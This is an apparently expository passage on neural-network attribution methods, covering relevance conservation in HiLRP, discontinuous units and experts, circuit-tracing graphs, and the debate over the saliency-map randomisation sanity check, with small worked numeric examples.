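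HiLRP sorts operations into four types: linear maps, products of two activations, normalisations or gates, and rearrangements. It holds the attention weights and the denominators fixed, and favours positive weights in the linear layers. Nishankar and colleagues prove that these rules conserve relevance, apart from the effects of biases and small stabilising constants, and tests of individual operations confirmed this to within rounding error. In complete models, however, between 13% and 77% of the class score reached the pixels. The team attributes the loss to the rule for convolutions and patch embeddings, and claims exact conservation only at the token level.

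Conservation can help find programming errors. Arras and colleagues suggest setting all biases to zero and checking that the relevance sums to the output. A wrong sum reveals a missing or faulty rule, as it did for DeepLIFT.

As with DeepLIFT, a correct sum is weak evidence that the individual scores are right, because with a thousand inputs it is only one equation constraining a thousand numbers. In the three-unit network, the z and z+ maps for class A both sum to the class score of 1, but they give x₁ opposite signs.

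When inputs interact, an attribution map generally cannot both sum to the output and give the effect of removing each input. For example, if x₁x₂x₃ = 24, setting any one factor to zero lowers the product by 24, so attributions that match all three removals must sum to 72.

Nishankar and colleagues also compared the maps with sampled Shapley values for segments of 50 images. HiLRP's rank correlations were 0.53 on Swin-T, 0.53 on PVT-v2 and 0.42 on EfficientViT-B2, compared with 0.19, 0.28 and 0.28 for Integrated Gradients. This comparison is better evidence for HiLRP than the sums, because it tests how the method divides the score among parts of the image.

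### Units and experts that switch

Some newer components, unlike ReLU, are discontinuous. One is JumpReLU, which outputs z if z exceeds a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. With θ = 1, raising z from 0.9 to 1.1 raises the output from 0 to 1.1. Many sparse feature models use JumpReLU. Researchers train these models to make a language model's activations easier to interpret by rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

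JumpReLU's derivative is 0 below the threshold θ and 1 above it, so holding the gate constant gives the derivative wherever one exists. If θ = 1, integrating this derivative from 0.9 to 1.1 gives 0.1 and misses the jump of 1 at the threshold. A conservative field always belongs to a continuous function, so JumpReLU, which is discontinuous, has no conservative field. The backward signal is the gradient of ReLU(z − θ), a continuous function that is lower than JumpReLU by θ whenever the unit is active. With several layers, a jump in one layer can switch units in the next at the same boundary, and then the backward signal may not be the gradient of any continuous function.

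Other sparse models keep the k largest values in a layer and set the rest to zero. Take two units with values 3 and 2.9, outgoing weights 5 and 1, and k = 1. The score is 15. If the second value rises to 3.1, the first unit switches off and the score drops to 3.1. The backward signal changes from (5, 0) to (0, 1), a jump of (−5, 1). The boundary where the two values are equal runs along (1, 1), and the dot product of the jump with this direction is −4. It would be 0 for the gradient of a continuous function. It is also 0 for max-pooling, because both inputs have the same outgoing weight.

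Mixture-of-experts models similarly choose between whole subnetworks, called experts. A small router gives each expert a probability, the model runs only the most probable experts, and it multiplies their outputs by the probabilities. Suppose two experts would add 4 and −2 to a score before this multiplication, and the router gives them probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. If the model runs only the more probable one, the score is 2.04. A tiny change to the input can reverse the probabilities and make the score −1.02.

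The ordinary gradient includes the effect of small changes in the chosen expert's probability. Holding the probability constant drops that term, just as the pullback does at a SiLU gate. Neither approach includes the effect of switching to another expert, and an expert that did not run receives no gradient. Some models rescale the chosen probabilities to sum to 1. If only one expert is chosen, its weight is then always 1, so even the ordinary gradient passes nothing back to the router. Forcing the model to use the other expert and rerunning it measures the effect of the switch directly.

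### Linear graphs from frozen attention

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic train a sparse model with JumpReLU features to imitate the feed-forward layers of a language model. For a given prompt, they replace those layers with the sparse model and add an error term wherever its output differs from theirs, so that the activations match the original exactly. They then freeze the attention weights and normalisation denominators at their values for that prompt.

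After this, the only remaining nonlinear step between one feature and the next is the receiving feature's own threshold. A feature's input before its threshold is a weighted sum of the earlier features, the token embeddings and the error terms, plus a constant. Each term in the sum is an attribution, and together the terms account exactly for the input. No product needs halving because only one factor of each product varies. The attributions form a graph whose arrows show how strongly each feature feeds another.

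This exactness holds only for the frozen model. In the original model, suppressing a feature can also change where later heads attend, the size of the denominators, and which features cross their thresholds. Ameisen and colleagues therefore check their graphs by altering features in the original model and observing the effects. The graphs show which nodes the error terms influence but don't explain what the error terms contain. They also omit features that stayed below their thresholds, even if the inactivity of those features was decisive.

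The largest omission is what determines where each head attends. Suppose a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". The graph can show information flowing from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it holds the attention weight fixed, so it cannot show why the head attended to that token. The attention score can be written as a sum over pairs of features, one from the query's token and one from the key's. Dividing each term between its two features again requires choosing between halving it and holding one factor constant.

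## The randomisation test and what it shows

If someone replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers and the attribution map stays the same, the map cannot show what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues based the randomisation test on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, and the test became the best-known evidence against guided backpropagation. Researchers later found a bug in the paper's code and disputed how much a failed test proves.

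### The original experiments

Cascading randomisation begins at the output layer and works towards the input, making one more layer random at each step. Independent randomisation makes a single layer random and keeps the trained weights everywhere else. After each change, Adebayo and colleagues recomputed the map for the same image and compared it with the original map.

Their main model was Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, which they randomised in 17 steps. They also tested a small convolutional network and a fully connected network on MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

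In another experiment, they randomised the training labels instead, and trained networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images until training accuracy exceeded 95%. Such a network has memorised its training set but classifies new images no better than chance, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

The test measured the similarity between two attribution maps in four ways. Two were rank correlations between the maps' scores, one with the signs and one without. The third was the structural similarity index, which compares small patches of the maps, and the fourth compared the directions of their edges.

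The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Grad-CAM makes a coarse map by weighting the channels of the last convolutional layer by their average derivatives. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. In one example, guided backpropagation maps of an X-ray looked almost the same for a network trained to estimate bone age and for the same network with completely random weights.

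Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. They also showed that the ordinary gradient of a single untrained filter can outline edges. In a one-dimensional example, the pixels are (1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5), and each ReLU unit receives the pixel to its left, plus twice its own pixel, minus the pixel to its right. The output is the sum of the units. Ignoring the ends of the row, only the fourth unit is inactive, because it receives 1 + 2 − 5 = −2. The derivative of the output is therefore 2 in the uniform areas but 1, 0 and 3 at the third, fourth and fifth pixels, next to the edge.

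### The bug in the guided maps

When Sixt and colleagues repeated the test, their guided maps did not match the published ones. They confirmed that a bug in the original implementation had kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps unchanged even when the randomisation reached the early layers.

In their own run on VGG-16, the guided map stayed identical when they randomised the last layer. The corrected finding is therefore narrower: the guided map depends on the weights of the early layers but not on those of the later ones. This agrees with the blurring Nie and colleagues saw when they randomised the first layer. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that earlier versions of the study gave significantly different and more extreme results, but it still counts guided backpropagation as failing the test.

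### Signs and black pixels

Adebayo and colleagues had earlier claimed, more broadly, that attribution methods in general are insensitive to the weights. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, traced this result to two choices in the analysis, which ignored the signs of the scores and, for Integrated Gradients, included pixels whose attribution was zero.

These choices can have a very large effect. Suppose a white digit covers a fifth of a black image, and we make two attribution maps by multiplying the image by each of two unrelated random gradients with mean zero. Both maps are zero on the black pixels, so every digit pixel ranks above every black one in absolute value. The rank correlation between the maps is about 0.98 if we take absolute values and about zero if we keep the signs.

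Gradient times input, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, show the shape of a digit whatever the network has learned. A viewer who sees the same digit in two heatmaps may not notice that the signs of the attributions are unrelated.

In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated the tests on image and text models. For Integrated Gradients on Inception, the rank correlation fell close to zero as soon as they randomised the last layer. DeepLIFT and the methods that leave the gradient unmodified all responded to randomisation, though the results depended on how the new weights were drawn.

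The test result can also depend on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies a smoothed version of guided backpropagation to predicted bounding-box edges in several detectors. The method fails the test on Faster R-CNN, even when all the detector's weights are randomised, but not on the other detectors.

### Why noisy maps score well

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues started from a conflict between randomisation tests and tests that alter the image. Several of them had helped develop LRP, which often does badly under randomisation. On three ImageNet networks, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies and measured how far the predicted probability fell. It fell much further when the patches were chosen using guided backpropagation or several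 LRP variants than when they were chosen using the gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. Under randomisation, however, guided backpropagation had done worse than those last three methods.

Part of their explanation concerns the structural similarity index. For patches from maps A and B, it is

[(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of each patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the patches are unrelated, σ_AB is zero and the second factor is close to zero, provided the scores vary enough. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps with given means and non-negative covariance, zero covariance gives the lowest expected value.

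A program that ignored the model and returned new random numbers each time would pass the randomisation test almost perfectly. Adebayo and colleagues' calibration supports this. When they compared gradient maps of 50 images with random noise, all four similarity measures averaged within 0.002 of zero. Gradients in deep ReLU networks also vary in a noise-like way, which may explain some of the gradient's good result on the test.

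Noise can lower the similarity between two maps, which is a good reason not to rank methods by how much their maps change. But noise cannot make two maps nearly identical, so a method whose maps stay the same still fails the test.

The randomisation and blurring tests can conflict without either being wrong. Under the input-alignment account, a map can highlight influential patches even if randomising only the upper layers barely changes it.

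### What survives when the top layers are random

Binder and colleagues also argue that maps should stay somewhat similar after the upper layers are randomised. A network's output can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers and g is the upper layers. If φ does not respond to a pixel, neither does the output, whatever the weights in g, so a good map gives that pixel a score of zero both before and after g is randomised. They randomised all layers of VGG-16 above layer 12 with five different seeds. The LRP maps continued to highlight faces, hats and the outline of a fish, while lakes and grass remained irrelevant.

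They add a probabilistic argument for inputs that φ does respond to. Suppose one group of activations is at least K times as large as another, and a unit above receives both groups through random weights with mean zero. Given that the large group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the small group contributes more is at most

½ − arctan(K/γ)/π, where γ = √(number of small activations / number of large ones)

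For K = 5 and groups of equal size, this is 6%. If the small activations are 100 times as numerous, it rises to 35%, so the argument is weak where there are a few strong activations and many weak ones. The theorem covers only one unit, and Binder and colleagues rely on experiments for whole networks. The theorem also does not explain Zheng and colleagues' results with only the smallest activations.

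The three-unit network shows how much similarity we should expect. At (2, 1), its two active hidden units output 3 and 1. If we replace their output weights with independent normal random numbers u₁ and u₂ with mean zero, gradient times input becomes

(2(u₁ + u₂), u₁ − u₂)

With random output weights, the gradient-based score of x₁ is larger in absolute value in about 70% of draws, but each score is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the other. Under the z+ rule, x₁ receives between two thirds and all of the relevance in every draw where at least one of the two weights is positive. The unchanged hidden layer explains why x₁ usually has the larger gradient-based score in absolute value, but the narrow range under z+ comes from the rule.

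Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, are another reason maps can stay similar after randomisation. Binder and colleagues randomised one convolution in the last block of ResNet-34. The scores of the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the originals, and the LRP map barely changed because most of the relevance passed through the skip connection. Since the model had barely changed either, a similar map was the correct result. This defence doesn't apply to the final layer, which no skip connection bypasses.

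Binder and colleagues accept that changing a model's weights should change its explanations. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect, not to compare methods that pass. They also suggest excluding inputs that the unrandomised layers do not respond to, and subtracting the part of the map that comes through skip connections.

### Tasks for which the correct map would not change

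Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, question the choice of images in the test. An MNIST image contains a digit on an empty background. A trained network should use the digit, and an untrained network may also respond to it because the image contains nothing else. Similar maps from the two networks would then be no evidence about the attribution method. ImageNet photographs have the same problem to a lesser degree, since many show one centred object.

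They express this as a confounding problem. The task determines both the trained model and the images used to test it, so they compare the trained and random models separately for each task and average the differences:

Λ(x) = Σₜ Pr(T = t | X = x) × (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′))

Here S(x; Mₜ) is the map for a model trained on task t, and M′ is an untrained model. The tasks can be artificial, as long as image x could occur in them.

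In one artificial task, they deleted the bottom half of 50% of the MNIST images and trained a network to detect the deletion. For a complete digit, this network's guided backpropagation map clearly differed from an untrained network's. They then added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit and trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. Both networks reached 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient each highlighted the object that each network needed for its task.

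They also paired small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon. The label depended only on the photograph from the first group of five classes. After a ResNet18 was fine-tuned to about 77% accuracy, its maps highlighted only the relevant photograph. When the network had not been fine-tuned, or had random weights, its maps highlighted both. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient again behaved alike.

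Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to guided backpropagation. Their evidence is example maps rather than similarity scores, but the effect is easy to see. The examples show that guided maps can depend on training, which rules out the strong claim that they are merely edge detectors.

These comparisons do not show that guided maps depend on the later layers, because the networks compared also differ in their convolutional layers, and the corrected experiments already showed that guided maps respond to those. In the pairs task, a network never needs to recognise the irrelevant group, so its convolutional layers can learn to ignore the photograph from that group. A stricter experiment would train one network with two output layers, one for the digit and one for the added shape, and check whether the guided map moves when the user switches between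 them.

### Evidence that does not rely on random weights

Sixt and colleagues' rank-one theorem, random-logit check and convergence measurements do not involve replacing trained weights, so they are still evidence against the z+ rule.

The objections to the randomisation test apply in part to the random-logit check. A noisy method can pass the check, and similar maps for two classes could be correct if the evidence for both lies on the same object. Gu and colleagues' photographs of zebras and elephants avoid the second problem, and the z+ maps still did not separate the two animals.

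Nie and colleagues' comparison of maps for two classes in a trained VGG-16 is the strongest evidence of this kind for guided backpropagation, because their image-recovery theorem covers only random networks.

### Attribution as a distribution over backward paths

*Playing the network backward* (2026) gives a way to examine the backward calculation before its results are turned into a picture. It builds on a 2025 result by Gaubert and Vlassopoulos that a ReLU network's output equals the value of a two-player game. The game starts at the output and moves back one layer at a time. At each unit, the player whose turn it is can stop for a payoff of 0 or continue for an expected payoff of z, the number the unit receives. Choosing the better option gives max(0, z), which is the ReLU.

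The Stopping Game is the version that reproduces the gradient. From an active unit, the path continues to a lower unit with probability proportional to the absolute value of the connecting weight. If that weight is negative, the turn passes to the opponent. Each step multiplies the path's weight by the sum of the absolute weights entering the unit, which restores the magnitudes lost when weights are turned into probabilities.

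For class A at (2, 1), the output weights are (1, −2, 1), whose absolute values sum to 4. The absolute weights into each hidden unit sum to 2, so the absolute weights of all paths from the output to the inputs sum to 8.

| Path from the output | Probability | Player at the end | Probability × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1, then x₁ | 1/8 | First | 1 |
| Unit 1, then x₂ | 1/8 | First | 1 |
| Unit 2, then x₁ | 1/4 | Opponent | 2 |
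| Unit 2, then x₂ | 1/4 | First | 2 |
| Unit 3, where it stops | 1/4 | None | 0 |

Subtracting the opponent's total from the first player's gives 1 − 2 = −1 for x₁ and 1 + 2 = 3 for x₂, which is the gradient. The paper proves this works for every ReLU network, given a convention for units that receive exactly zero.

The Routing Game reproduces the alpha-beta rule. At each active unit, the path takes a positive or negative branch with equal probability, then chooses a lower unit in proportion to its contribution of that sign. The positive branch multiplies the path's weight by 2α, while the negative branch multiplies it by 2β and again passes the turn. The alpha-beta map is the difference between the players' totals, multiplied by the class score. With α = 2 and β = 1, the map for class A is again (2/3, 7/3).

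### A distance between calculations

Two networks of the same design define two probability distributions over the same set of paths. *Playing the network backward* compares them with the Hellinger distance:

H = √(1 − Σ √(p(path) q(path)))

The sum runs over all paths, and p and q are a path's probabilities in the two networks. H is 0 if the distributions are equal and 1 if they have no path in common. The sum factorises along the layers, so a single backward pass can compute it without listing every path.

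Under cascading randomisation, H rose sharply in both games at the first random layer and then stayed near its value for a fully random network. The maps often changed less. On ViT-B/16, an image transformer, the alpha-beta map kept an absolute-value rank correlation of 0.454 with the original after full randomisation, the highest of all the methods tested. Across individual images, H was almost unrelated to the similarity of the maps, with rank correlations of at most 0.19 in magnitude.

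The calculation can therefore depend on the weights while the map hardly does. An attribution map adds up all the paths that reach each pixel, and very different sets of paths can have similar totals. If a trained network and a random one produce the same map, a user who sees only the map will draw the same conclusions about both. The paper accepts that the maps still fail the randomisation test. A developer could examine the paths instead, but the paths would then be the explanation and would need their own tests of faithfulness.

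A large H is also weak evidence that the calculation captures something useful. The next table compares the original calculation for class A at (2, 1) with three alternatives.

| Change | H, Stopping Game | H, Routing Game | Effect on the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain class B instead | 0.43 | 0 | (−1, 3) becomes (1, 3) |
| Multiply the output weights by 10 | 0 | 0 | Ten times as large |
| Swap units 1 and 2 with all their weights | 0.87 | 1 | None |

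Swapping two hidden units leaves the function unchanged but makes the distance H large, because H depends on which unit is which. H therefore lacks implementation invariance. As the paper notes, H also ignores the path weights, so it cannot distinguish one setting of α and β from another. In the Routing Game, the two classes have identical path distributions, and their alpha-beta maps differ only in scale.

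H also increases with depth. If two networks overlapped by 0.9 at every step, the total overlap after 16 layers would be 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.19, and H would be 0.90. This measure therefore separates a trained network from a random one easily, and that separation does not show that the calculation explains a prediction.

### Reading a failure or a pass

A failed test counts against a method only if the model's responses to the input have changed. In the three-unit network at (2, 1), unit 3 is inactive. Replacing its incoming weights (−1, 1) with (−1, −1) leaves it inactive, so the scores and gradients stay the same, and the map should too. A tester can check whether the responses have changed by covering the same parts of the image for both networks and comparing the effects on their scores. If the effects differ but the signed maps are the same, the map misdescribes the effects in at least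 one of the networks.

The conclusion then applies to the layers randomised, the method of drawing new weights, and the networks and images tested. Sarpong and Commey trace failures of this kind to the assumptions built into each attribution method. For guided backpropagation and the z+ rule, the assumption is that discarding negative signals or contributions doesn't remove what distinguishes the classes.

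A method can pass the randomisation test without showing how each input affects the class score. Gupta and Arora (2019) helped existing methods pass by computing a map for every class and making the classes compete for each pixel. The simplest version keeps a pixel's score only in the map where it is highest and sets it to zero in the others. At (2, 1), the guided maps are (1, 1) for class A and (2, 2) for class B, so this leaves (0, 0) for A and (2, 2) for B. The maps now depend on the class, but neither shows that increasing x₁ lowers the score of class A.

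Researchers still conclude more from passing the randomisation test than it supports. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low correlations between its model's maps before and after randomisation, and says these suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". But maps of random noise would also have low correlations. Supporting that conclusion would require altering the highlighted regions and checking that the trained model responds as the map predicts.
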